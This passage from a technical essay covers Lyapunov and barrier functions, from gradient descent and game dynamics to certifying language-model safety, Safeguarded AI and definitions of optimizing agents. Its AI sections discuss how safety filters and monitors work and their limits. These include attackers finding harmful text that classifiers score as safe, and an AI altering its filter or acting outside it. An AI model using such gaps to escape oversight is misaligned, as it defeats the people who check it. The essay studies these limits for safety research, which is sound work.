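The bracket is positive when η < 2/L, so every such step lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero. The parabola ℓ = 5w² has curvature 10, so its step size limit is 0.2. A step size of 0.19 multiplies w by 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, so w changes sign at every step but converges to zero. A step size of 0.21 multiplies w by −1.1, and w diverges.

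Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the total of all the guaranteed decreases is finite, so the gradient tends to zero. The final weights may still not be the best ones, because the gradient also vanishes at poor local minima and at saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others.

### Why momentum can raise the loss

The direction with the highest curvature limits the step size for all the others. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a quadratic with curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. With a step size of 0.09, each step multiplies the error by −0.8 in the steep direction and by 0.91 in the shallow one. Raising the step size to 0.11 slightly speeds up progress in the shallow direction, where the factor falls to 0.89, but the factor in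 the steep direction becomes −1.2, so the error there grows with each step.

Momentum methods speed up progress in shallow directions by adding part of the previous step to the present one. Yurii Nesterov published a famous version in 1983. Su, Boyd and Candès (2015), in *A Differential Equation for Modeling Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, showed that for small steps it follows

w'' + (3/t)w' + ∇ℓ(w) = 0.

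This describes a ball rolling on the surface of the loss, with friction that weakens over time. The state now includes the velocity w', and the ball can roll through the bottom of a valley and up the other side. For ℓ = ½w², a ball released at w = 1 reaches the bottom at time 3.83 and continues to about −0.13 at time 5.14, while the loss rises from 0 to 0.009.

The loss alone is therefore not a Lyapunov function, but Su and colleagues found one that includes the velocity. Let w* be a minimum and ℓ* the loss there. Their function also depends on time:

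V = t²(ℓ(w) − ℓ*) + 2‖w + ½tw' − w*‖².

In the example, V falls from 0.32 to 0.27 while the loss rises. In general, differentiating V and using the equation of motion to replace w'' cancels every term that contains the velocity, which leaves

V' = 2t[ℓ(w) − ℓ* − ∇ℓ(w) · (w − w*)].

If ℓ is convex, it lies on or above each of its tangents, so the square bracket is never positive. V therefore stays at or below its starting value, which gives

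ℓ(w(t)) − ℓ* ≤ 2‖w(0) − w*‖²/t².

If training starts at distance 1 from the minimum, this bound is 0.0002 at time 100. Without momentum, the bound is ‖w(0) − w*‖²/(2t), which is 0.005 for the same start and time.

A proof for the differential equation does not automatically carry over to an algorithm that takes finite steps. Wilson, Recht and Jordan (2016), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Momentum Methods in Optimization*, use the discrete function

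V_k = ½‖z_k − w*‖² + A_k(ℓ(y_k) − ℓ*),

where y_k is the current position, z_k combines position and velocity, and the weight A_k grows with k. A simple discretization adds an error proportional to the squared gradient, which can make V rise. Nesterov's method also takes an ordinary gradient step, and the decrease that the descent lemma guarantees for that step outweighs the error. Wilson and colleagues prove that such functions are equivalent to "estimate sequences", the technique Nesterov had used, which many readers regarded as an algebraic trick.

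### Finding the functions automatically

Taylor, Van Scoy and Lessard (2018), in *Lyapunov Functions for First-Order Methods*, use a computer to search for V. They consider all losses whose curvature lies between two positive numbers, μ and L, and look for a V that falls by a factor of ρ² at each step. V is quadratic in the recent positions and gradients and linear in the recent losses.

V is hard to find because it must fall for every loss in the class. Taylor and colleagues replace the unknown loss with a finite list of inequalities. A set of positions, gradients and loss values satisfies these inequalities exactly when some loss in the class produces that set. The search for V then becomes a semidefinite program whose size does not depend on the number of weights. If the program has no solution, no V of this form works in every dimension. Repeating the search for different values of ρ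 gives the fastest rate provable with such a V.

For L = 100μ, the error bound for gradient descent with step size 1/L shrinks by 1% per step, so reducing it a thousandfold takes about 690 steps. The bound for the triple momentum method, a later relative of Nesterov's method, shrinks by 10% per step, so the same reduction takes about 66 steps. Upadhyaya, Banert and colleagues (2023), in *Automated tight Lyapunov analysis for first-order methods*, extend the search to many more methods and to losses with sharp corners.

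These guarantees don't cover ordinary neural networks, because their losses are not convex.

### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues tested whether the descent lemma describes real training. They trained networks by gradient descent, using the whole training set at each step, which removes the randomness of the usual method. They also measured the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss at the current weights.

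In one experiment, a small network learned to classify 5,000 images with step size 0.01, for which the limit on curvature is 2/η = 200. The sharpness rose until it reached 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as they would on a parabola. About 215 steps later, the oscillations were large enough to make the loss jump. But training did not diverge, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. The loss rose many times but kept falling over longer spans. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

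The same pattern appeared in many types of network, including a small language model. Reducing the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 during training made the sharpness rise again until it reached the new limit. With momentum, the sharpness levelled off at a different value, where the momentum method becomes unstable on a parabola. Sharpness rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

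The lemma is correct, but its assumption fails because the curvature exceeds 2/η. A smaller step size would restore the assumption but make training much slower. Cohen and colleagues approximated training with infinitely small steps for an image classifier called VGG, and the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A step size that stays below the limit throughout would have to be less than 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a step size of 0.16.

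Ordinary training estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step, and the sharpness then need not settle at a fixed value. Cohen and colleagues found that even the expected loss rises on some steps, so the loss is not a supermartingale either. The loss still falls over longer spans, which resembles a multi-step descent condition, but the experiments show this only for particular runs.

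### Explanations for the edge

Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee proposed a mechanism called self-stabilization in 2022. Suppose the weights oscillate by ±a around a central path, along a direction with curvature λ. This adds ½λa² to the loss on average. Gradient descent also reduces this extra loss by moving the weights towards regions where λ is smaller. This effect strengthens as the oscillation grows, so the sharpness falls below 2/η and the oscillation dies down. The sharpness can then rise again.

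Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, constructed a simple function that behaves this way and proved that training on it ends with a sharpness close to 2/η. In 2024 Jeremy Cohen and others described training at the edge with a "central flow", a differential equation for the path averaged over the oscillations. *Product-Stability* (2026) gives a convergence proof, and *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) uses the theory of abrupt changes in dynamical systems. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports that training sometimes exceeds the predicted threshold, by amounts that depend on the training algorithm, and proposes a corrected threshold that removes most of these differences.

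Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested whether language models with up to 787 million weights train at the edge of stability. The simple test against 2/η doesn't work with random batches and adaptive step sizes. The researchers instead replaced the loss at a given point in training with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training on it at several step sizes. In one run, the simulated weights stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual step size but diverged at 1.2 times, so the run was close to the edge.

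Across more than 3,000 saved states from over 100 runs, Cai and colleagues found that training is often, but not always, at the edge. It can leave the edge when the step size shrinks late in training, and it does not reach the edge if the batches are too small. Some runs with very large steps went far beyond the edge. At the largest peak step size reported, the simulations diverged with steps about a tenth as large as those actually used. Training continued in such runs, but they ended with a higher loss.

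They also had to correct for the loss always curving slightly downwards in some directions. Under the quadratic approximation, the weights diverge in such directions at every step size, but the real training remained stable. Cai and colleagues conclude that there is still no unified understanding of the edge of stability.

### Games in which learning circles

Some systems consist of two networks with opposing objectives. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network produces artificial images while the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. Each network has its own loss, and a step that lowers one loss may raise the other.

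The simplest example is a game with payoff xy. One player controls x and wants the payoff to be large, while the other controls y and wants it to be small. At the equilibrium (0, 0), neither can gain by moving alone. If both follow their own gradients continuously,

x' = y, y' = −x,

and (x² + y²)' = 2xy − 2xy = 0. The players circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. Like the frictionless pendulum, the system is stable but not asymptotically stable.

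With finite steps, the outcome depends on the order of moves. If both players move at once, x becomes x + ηy and y becomes y − ηx, so the squared distance grows by a factor of 1 + η² per step. In *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) study players who take turns, so the second responds to the first player's new position. In this game, taking turns keeps x² + y² + ηxy exactly constant, and for η < 2 the players remain on an ellipse. A third method, extragradient, computes where both players would move, then uses the gradients at that point for the actual step. The table compares the methods for η = 0.1.

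| Method | Squared distance from equilibrium | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous play | Constant | Circles |
| Simultaneous steps | Grows by 1% per step | Spirals outwards |
| Alternating steps | Varies by about 5% either way | Stays on an ellipse |
| Extragradient | Falls by about 1% per step | Converges |

*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) finds similar cycles when the players adjust parameters that determine x and y indirectly, as the weights of a network do. Learning may also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium of the underlying game.

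### No rule converges in every game

A better learning rule stops the circling in this game, but no rule in a broad class converges in every game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly random ones, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) consider every continuous, deterministic rule that never moves the players away from an equilibrium. In their sense, such a rule converges if some continuous function V falls along its trajectories everywhere except at equilibria, and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They prove that for one game with two players and three options each, no such rule converges.

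The equilibria of that game form a closed loop, whereas the space of all strategies has no holes. The contradiction can be seen as follows:

1. Suppose a suitable V exists. It is lowest on the loop, so a sufficiently small sublevel set is a thin tube around the loop.
2. The strategy space has no holes, so it contains a surface that fills the loop, as a soap film fills a wire ring.
3. Let every point of the surface move according to the rule. After a long enough time they are all inside the tube, while the loop itself has not moved.
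4. The surface now fills the loop without leaving the tube. That is impossible, because the tube has a hole in the middle.

The theorem has a narrow scope. A continuous loop of equilibria requires exact coincidences between payoffs, and almost all games have only isolated equilibria. In those games, the trivial rule of picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it converges, with the distance to it as V. But the equilibrium has to be found first, and no efficient algorithm for that is known. The theorem also doesn't cover random rules. Jumping to random strategies eventually gets arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, though it may take exponentially long.

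An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), gives a related result for approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the failure persists for amounts up to about 0.09. It also persists under small changes to the payoffs, so it does not depend on exact coincidences. However, this result requires the approximate equilibria to be the only places where play can settle or cycle.

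In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) prove that no convergent rule can have both steps and a Lyapunov function that a computer can calculate efficiently, unless two classes of problems, PPAD and CLS, are the same. PPAD contains the problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium. CLS contains the PPAD problems that also reduce to repeated local improvement, and most researchers believe it is smaller than PPAD. The theorem applies even if the rule needs exponentially many steps. They conjecture, but have not proved, that a convergent rule cannot even have efficiently computable steps.

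### From a falling loss to the system's behaviour

When a single network's training loss falls, its average error on the training data shrinks, but its error on some examples may still grow. If the loss falls from 1 to 0.5 on 90% of the examples and rises from 1 to 2 on the rest, the average falls from 1 to 0.65. Training at the edge of stability can contribute to such differences. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) shows that the drift towards lower sharpness affects groups of examples unequally, depending on how closely the gradient of each group's loss aligns with the gradient of the sharpness.

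Even a loss of zero does not determine what the network does with new inputs. Suppose the training data pair the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with the outputs 0, 1 and 2. The functions x and x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both fit these data perfectly, but for the input 3 they give 3 and 9.

If the network controls a machine, small errors can also build up over time. For example, the controller u = −1.5x halves the state of the system x⁺ = 2x + u at every step. If a network trained to imitate this controller learns u = −0.9x instead, and all the training states lie within 0.01 of zero, its mean squared error is at most 0.000036. Yet the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.1x, which diverges from every start except zero. A descent test on the machine's state detects this divergence, which the training loss does not reveal, because V = x² grows by 21% at every step.

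## Can descent conditions be imposed on language models and advanced AI?

Descent conditions can constrain a language model's internal computation or a machine that takes the model's advice. They can't yet prove that a language model's behaviour is harmless, because nobody has a function that reliably measures harm. The most ambitious programme in this area now concentrates on proofs about software that AI systems write.

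### State, model and function

The method needs a state, a rule for how the state changes, and a function V whose value tracks something people care about. A language model has the first two. Its state is the text so far, a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its rule is the network, which gives the exact probability of every possible next token.

A Lyapunov function is harder to find for a language model. A classifier can score text for toxicity, but the sentence "transfer the money today" could come from an account's owner or a fraudster, and the words don't show which. If the model can also use tools, the state has to include the account, the computer and the people the model deals with, and no exact rule describes how these change.

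In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, needs control theory and stability analysis. Much of this research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise, whereas a stability proof covers a range of conditions. A proof has this advantage only if its equation of motion fits the real system.

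### Barrier control of text generation

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, apply a barrier inside a transformer. A transformer represents each token by a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Following a 2025 model by Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada, they treat depth in the network as time and the layers as a continuous flow. The state is the list of all token vectors, so a trajectory is the path of these vectors through the network, not the growing text.

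A classifier gives the last token's vector a toxicity score, and the barrier is

h = γ − score,

where γ is the highest acceptable score. The controller acts only on the first token's vector. Attention, the mechanism through which tokens influence one another, carries the effect to the last token. The input therefore appears only in the second derivative of h, and the filter needs a high-order barrier.

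The 2025 filter keeps h at or above zero but lets it come arbitrarily close. Singh and colleagues keep h above a margin ε by using a function that becomes infinite there:

V = ln(h/(h − ε)), with V' ≤ −β(V − V(h_c)).

Here β > 0 sets the speed of recovery, and h_c is a target clearance above ε. V can't reach zero because h can't exceed γ, so the condition requires V to fall only while h is below h_c. The table shows what the condition requires for the values used in the simulation, γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2.

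| Clearance h | V | Lowest permitted rate of change of h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.10 | +0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | +0.12 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | −0.28 |

As a result, h never drops below 0.3, or below its starting value if that is lower. The starting state must satisfy the condition, because the input can't change the rate of h immediately. A prompt with h = 0.15 satisfies it only if h is rising by at least 0.10 per unit of time. The filter then applies the smallest correction that maintains the condition.

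The simulation has two tokens on a circle and one attention head. The score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the last token and a fixed safe direction. The threshold allows angles up to 60 degrees, and the margin reduces this limit to 53 degrees. The disturbances are errors in the input, chosen to do the most harm. The table compares the filter with the 2025 version.

| Measure | 2025 filter | Filter with margin |
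|---|---|---|
| Median of the smallest h in each run | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Runs that crossed the threshold, no disturbance | 0% | 0% |
| The same, disturbance up to 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| The same, disturbance up to 0.20 | 78% | 65% |
| Control effort (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The extra clearance took about 56 times as much control effort. Even without disturbances, two of the 150 runs violated the margin. The theorem assumes that the controller acts continuously, and Singh and colleagues think the simulation's finite time steps may explain these failures. Lowering the ordinary filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would be a simpler way to keep a margin of 0.1, but they don't report that comparison.

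The guarantee also depends on two conditions that must be certified for each model. First, changes to the first token must be able to move the last token in every direction, which they can do wherever a determinant computed from the attention weights is nonzero. At any one state, the determinant is nonzero for almost all possible weights, but in a particular model it may be zero at some states, so the check must cover the whole region in which the filter will operate. Second, the gradient of the toxicity score must not be zero anywhere in that region. This excludes the states with the lowest scores, near which the required correction can grow without limit.

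The classifier also has to be smooth. If it isn't, the filter can use a smooth approximation with a smaller margin. For example, an approximation error of up to 0.04 reduces a margin of 0.1 to 0.06.

Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed language models. They omit separate layers and the random choice of the next token from their equations, and leave tests on pretrained models to future work.

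*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies barrier conditions to real language models. It treats classifiers of a model's internal vectors as barriers and steers the vectors during generation, without changing the model's weights. This substantially reduced successful attacks and unsafe outputs across several families of models. The guarantee holds only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property. If an attacker finds harmful text that the classifiers score as safe, the attack can succeed without violating any barrier condition.

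### Distance in the space of weights

Firms usually validate a model before relying on it and assume it stays the same afterwards. A model that keeps learning during use breaks this assumption. Two papers from August 2026 address this problem with Lyapunov functions of the model's weights.

In *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, Nagaraj (2026) defines V as half the squared distance from a model's current weights to the nearest point in a set of validated weights. If V satisfies a descent condition, learning may move the weights away from this set, but they drift back. Randomness in the training data keeps them moving, so the expected value of V falls only to a positive floor. In a simple model where d weights return at rate α under noise of strength σ, the floor is σ²d/(4α).

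Such a proof would show that the weights stay close to validated ones. The behaviour may still change, because distance in weight space and change in behaviour can be very different:

- The tiny network y = a · max(0, bx) computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. This change makes V about 41 but has no effect on behaviour.
- Suppose a filter blocks a request x whenever wx > 0. Changing w from 0.01 to −0.01 makes V only 0.0002, but the filter now blocks everything it used to allow and allows everything it used to block.

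Limiting how far the weights move would limit changes in behaviour if a unit change in the weights could alter the outputs by at most a known amount L. In a deep network, each layer can amplify the changes made by earlier ones, so worst-case values of L are usually too large to be useful.

Nagaraj recognises the problem and calls weight distance an inadequate main measure. The paper's monitoring therefore relies on how much the model's output probabilities change on a fixed set of reference inputs. This measures the model's behaviour more directly, but only on those inputs. Even V = 0 shows only that the weights belong to the validated set, so any harmful response that validation missed remains.

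The other paper is about models that influence one another's training. Nagaraj (2026), in *Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance*, takes V to be half the sum of the squared weights of all the models. For two models, leaving out noise and a shared training target, the equations are

W₁' = −αW₁ − γW₂, W₂' = −αW₂ − γW₁,

where γ now measures the strength of the influence. Each model is stable by itself, but the difference W₁ − W₂ changes at γ − α times its own size, so it grows without bound if γ exceeds α. For larger groups the limit on γ depends on who influences whom. With five models and α = 0.1, it is 0.40 if all influence one another equally, 0.124 if they form a ring, and 0.10 if four of them are linked only to a central one.

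These limits depend on the sign of the coupling. Nagaraj describes each model as pulled towards an average that includes the others' weights, but in the equations each model moves away from the others' weights. If two models moved towards each other instead, with the terms γ(W₂ − W₁) and γ(W₁ − W₂), the difference between their weights would shrink at the rate α + 2γ, and no amount of coupling would cause instability.

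Nagaraj acknowledges other limitations. V = 0 means every weight is zero, which would destroy a language model, so the paper recommends interpreting W as a few summary coordinates measured from a validated reference point. The simulations confirm the algebra but involve no trained networks.

Nagaraj also rejects a scheme in which a firm regularly proves that the descent inequality holds at its models' current weights. If the declared coefficients are in the stable range, the inequality holds at all weights, and the margin is wider for larger weights. Models whose weights had grown out of control would therefore pass most easily. Nagaraj instead proposes a cryptographic proof that the declared coefficients are in the stable range, which keeps the pattern of influence secret. This proof also doesn't show whether real training follows the declared equations.

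### Language models that advise a controller

A language model responds too slowly to balance a robot directly, but it can set goals for a faster controller. Du and Chan (2026) survey such systems in *Large Language Models in the Loop*. In their general scheme, the language model sets targets, limits or other parameters every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller reacts within milliseconds. A safety filter checks these settings before they take effect.

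The language model's faults can be treated as familiar problems of control over a network. A slow answer is a delay, and a failed request is a lost message, after which the controller keeps its previous settings. A plausible but wrong answer is a disturbance. If an error of size δ in the settings changes the controller's input by at most Lδ, and the fast loop is input-to-state stable, the state ends up within a distance of its goal that depends on the size of the errors.

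Suppose a language model sets the target r for a room's temperature T, and the heating follows T' = −2(T − r). If the right target is 20 degrees and the language model is never wrong by more than half a degree, the temperature ends up between 19.5 and 20.5. If the model writes 200 instead of 20, the controller drives the temperature towards 200 just as stably. Restricting targets to between 16 and 24 degrees limits the error to 4 degrees, however badly the language model performs.

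Du and Chan assume only that large errors are improbable, which may not be enough over a long period. If one answer in a thousand has an error above the assumed bound, errors are independent, and the controller queries the language model every minute, the chance of at least one such error in a day is 76%. If the language model can also change the controller's gains or switch between modes, the designer needs one V that decreases under all permitted settings, or a limit on how often the settings change.

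Du and Chan call their stability argument a design template rather than a theorem, because each system needs its own error bound and proof. They find that more capable systems often have weaker formal assurances, and they regard the widespread lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a general strategy called guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

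- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

A verified controller is a small example. For the car with limited brakes, the world model is the equation of motion, the specification is that the distance to the obstacle never becomes negative, and the proof is the barrier and its inequality.

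Dalrymple also launched Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann describes Lyapunov functions as the canonical example of a certificate that is much easier to check than to find. AI systems can search for the certificate, while a small trusted program checks it. The thesis also lists barrier functions and reach-avoid supermartingales. A specification might limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system did nothing.

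The original thesis of early 2024 had a more political aim. Showing that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

ARIA has also changed its technical plan. It cancelled funding for a specialised machine-learning team because, as Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

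According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in December 2026, the programme has £59 million, of which £22 million supports eight cybersecurity projects. These range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

The new focus largely shifts the proofs from AI systems to what they make. A proof that a firewall blocks certain traffic holds no matter who wrote the firewall, so people can use code from an AI system they don't trust. But the proof doesn't limit what that system does elsewhere.

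### Objections and replies

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model. A general assistant affects people, markets and institutions, and no equations describe these well enough for a proof. Safeguarded AI avoids much of this difficulty by starting with software, whose behaviour follows from its code and the hardware it runs on. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

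For less predictable domains, the thesis proposes models that leave some quantities uncertain, and monitors that compare the model with what happens. However, a proof that covers more possibilities is harder to obtain, and a monitor may miss small violations. These proposals make the approach plausible for a power grid or a medical device, but much less so for an assistant that can talk to anyone about anything.

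A second difficulty is specifying harm. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that the definition of safety is unstable because each new stakeholder may classify more behaviours as unsafe. If ten people each rule out a different tenth of all possible behaviours, nothing acceptable remains. This argument assumes that everyone has a veto. The thesis instead proposes that stakeholders deliberate over acceptable risks, and describes finding formal methods of bargaining between their preferences as an open challenge. It also notes that, as machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions that people have to review. Narrow specifications, such as a minimum distance or a maximum voltage, are much easier to agree on.

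*The Alignment Trap* shows that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all and behaves catastrophically on an untested input. This is a strong argument against relying on tests, but a certificate covers every state in its region, tested or not.

Several papers argue that some safety guarantees are impossible. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. NIST (2026), the US standards institute where Vassilev works, presents this as support for continuous monitoring and updating. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives a related theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no verifier for sufficiently general systems can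 settle every case correctly in reasonable time. It accepts that one can check a fixed system, but argues that no algorithm can extend the result to every change the system makes to itself.

Like the undecidability of stability, these limits apply to methods that must work for every case. They don't rule out a verifier whose approvals are always correct but that sometimes fails to approve a safe system. A gatekeeper could refuse any action or update without a valid proof, though this would block some harmless ones.

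A proof can also remain valid when an AI system changes, if the proof doesn't depend on how that system works. Perkins and Barto's guarantee held for any learner, and a safety filter enforces its barrier condition whether the proposed input comes from a person, an old network or a new one. This protection fails if the AI system can alter the filter or act through a channel the filter doesn't control.

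## Does a goal-directed agent have a Lyapunov function?

A system that reliably reaches a goal usually has a Lyapunov function, but so does a cup of tea cooling to room temperature. Charles Conley proved that every system whose states form a closed and bounded space has a similar function, though sometimes only a constant one. Having such a function therefore doesn't distinguish agents from other systems, and we can't infer an agent's goal from it. According to a popular argument, nearly safe AI systems will tend to become safer, but nobody has yet defined the quantity that would have to decrease.

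### Optimizing systems

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, proposed a definition of optimization that does not mention minds. An optimizing system tends to move from any configuration in a broad basin of attraction towards a smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes whatever does the optimizing and whatever is acted on. For example, builders, bricks and a blueprint in a sealed chamber form one system. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day.

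In stability theory, the definition's basin is a region of attraction, and its target is an invariant set that attracts the states around it. After a disturbance, the system still converges to the target if the state remains inside the basin. The table applies this to four of Flint's cases.

| System | Basin | Target | Optimizing system? | In terms of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Anywhere in the valley | The lowest point | Yes | Asymptotically stable equilibrium |
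| Satellite | None | Its present orbit | No | A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit |
| Tree | Any living tree or seed | All fully grown shapes | Yes | Attracting set with many members |
| Water in a capped bottle | All water inside | The same set | No | Invariant set that attracts nothing from outside |

The tree has no separate part that does the optimizing. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape, but not its tendency to reach one of the fully grown shapes. A robot programmed to bring the ball to the bottom is a separate part. It makes the system more robust because it can lift the ball over a barrier, but it also adds weak points, since one wrong bit in its memory may disable it.

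According to a review appended to Flint's essay, the definition just restates the standard definition of an attractor, and the clause about disturbances is redundant. The objection holds for a single push, which only gives the system a new starting state. But a continuing push can keep the system from settling at the attractor, as a constant disturbance does in the earlier example x' = −x + (x² + 1)u.

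The verdicts also depend on how one defines the system and its target. If the system includes the thin air that slows a low satellite, the satellite spirals down and the Earth's surface becomes its target. Flint also denies that moving billiard balls form an optimizing system, because shifting one ball changes where they all come to rest. But if the target is every arrangement in which all the balls are at rest, friction brings them there from any start, however they are disturbed on the way, and their kinetic energy serves as V.

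### How small must the target be?

Daniel Filan devised the bottle-cap case to test definitions of an optimizer. Some definitions absurdly count the cap as one because it keeps the water in a small part of the space the water could occupy. Flint excludes the cap because the basin is no larger than the target. Critics point out that his definition doesn't specify the relative sizes of the two. If the cap let water molecules in but not out, every molecule in a sealed room would eventually end up in the bottle. Whether the bottle then counts as an optimizer depends on whether one draws the basin around the bottle or around the room.

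The universe tends towards disorder, but disordered states already make up almost all possible states, so Flint calls it at best an extremely weak optimizing system. One could equally call it a strong one, because nearly every state leads to disorder.

Lyapunov theory doesn't determine which set of states is a system's target. For x' = −x on the interval from −1 to 1, the target could be the point 0, the middle half of the interval or the middle 99%. Each is a sublevel set of V = x², and each attracts every state.

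Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier measure of optimization power avoids this choice by starting from an agent's preferences. It is based on the probability that an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would arise by chance. If that probability is 1 in 1,024, the power is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. This gives a continuous scale, whereas Flint's definition only separates target states from the rest. But it requires a preference ordering and a probability for each outcome, and a lucky accident scores as highly as a reliable process. Filan offers the human liver as a counterexample. Nobody could earn a lot of money without a liver, so the measure may count the liver as an optimizer of income. Flint replies that only the whole system optimizes, and compares asking which part does the optimizing to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

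### Conley's theorem

Conley's theorem of 1978 shows how common Lyapunov functions are, so having one may not be a sharper test of whether a system is goal-directed. Norton (1995), *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems*, presents the theorem for a continuous rule f applied in steps on a compact metric space, which for lists of numbers means a closed and bounded set. The theorem separates states that the system can return to, if arbitrarily small errors are allowed, from states that it leaves for good.

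An ε-pseudo-orbit is a sequence of states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ in which each step follows the rule up to an error smaller than ε:

distance between f(x_k) and x_{k+1} < ε.

A state is chain recurrent if, for every ε > 0, such a sequence of at least one step leads from the state back to itself. Two chain-recurrent states belong to the same component if, for every ε > 0, such sequences lead from each to the other.

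Norton gives two examples on a circle, where θ is the angle and 0 < α < ½. In both, the only fixed points are the top (θ = π/2) and the bottom (θ = −π/2).

- Under θ → θ + α cos θ, every other state moves up towards the top. With α = 0.4, the state 0 moves to 0.4, and errors smaller than 0.4 can never bring it back. Only the two fixed points are chain recurrent.
- Under θ → θ + α cos²θ, every other state moves anticlockwise. It slows down at each fixed point, but a tiny error carries it past, and it can go all the way round. Every state is chain recurrent, even though every true trajectory tends to a fixed point.

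Conley's theorem guarantees a complete Lyapunov function, which is a continuous function V that falls strictly along trajectories outside the chain-recurrent set, is constant on each component of that set, and takes different values on different components. For the rule with cos θ, V = 1 − sin θ works, falling from 2 at the bottom to 0 at the top. V must be constant for the rule with cos²θ, and also for the earlier example φ' = 1 − cos φ, in which every trajectory converges to an unstable equilibrium.

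The proof builds V from the system's attractors, of which there are at most countably many. For the n-th attractor there is a function gₙ that is 0 on the attractor and 1 at every state that does not tend to it, and falls along trajectories in between. Then

V = 2g₁/3 + 2g₂/9 + 2g₃/27 + …

At a chain-recurrent state, every gₙ is 0 or 1, so V written in base 3 contains only the digits 0 and 2. States in different components differ in at least one digit, so V gives them different values.

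In continuous time, the definition of chain recurrence must require a minimum time between errors, because otherwise they could add up to a completely different motion. Lewis (2025), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*, treats continuous and discrete time together, includes systems that cannot run backwards, and corrects mistakes in earlier proofs. Lewis also warns that the chain-recurrent part can be extremely complicated.

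The theorem applies to both a robot in a sealed room and a cup of tea in the same room, if one models their possible states as a compact space. V may be constant, as it is for a frictionless pendulum, but even a falling V is not a sign of agency, because V also falls for the tea. The theorem also doesn't define the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* notes that the usual mathematical theories of change describe closed systems, which need modification before an agent can act on them.

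### The same behaviour with different goals

Suppose we already know that a system is an agent. It would be natural to read its goal from V, with lower values for better states. But V is not unique. For the system

x' = −x, y' = −y,

both V₁ = x² + y² and V₂ = x² + 10y² satisfy V' = −2V. At the state (3, 0) both equal 9, while at (0, 1) V₁ is 1 and V₂ is 10. So V₁ ranks (0, 1) as better than (3, 0), and V₂ ranks it as worse. In this system, every trajectory runs straight towards the origin, so descent only restricts how V ranks states on the same ray.

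Assuming that the agent behaves optimally doesn't remove the ambiguity. Let the agent choose both velocities, x' = u and y' = w, and let it minimise the total of

x² + u² + y² + w²

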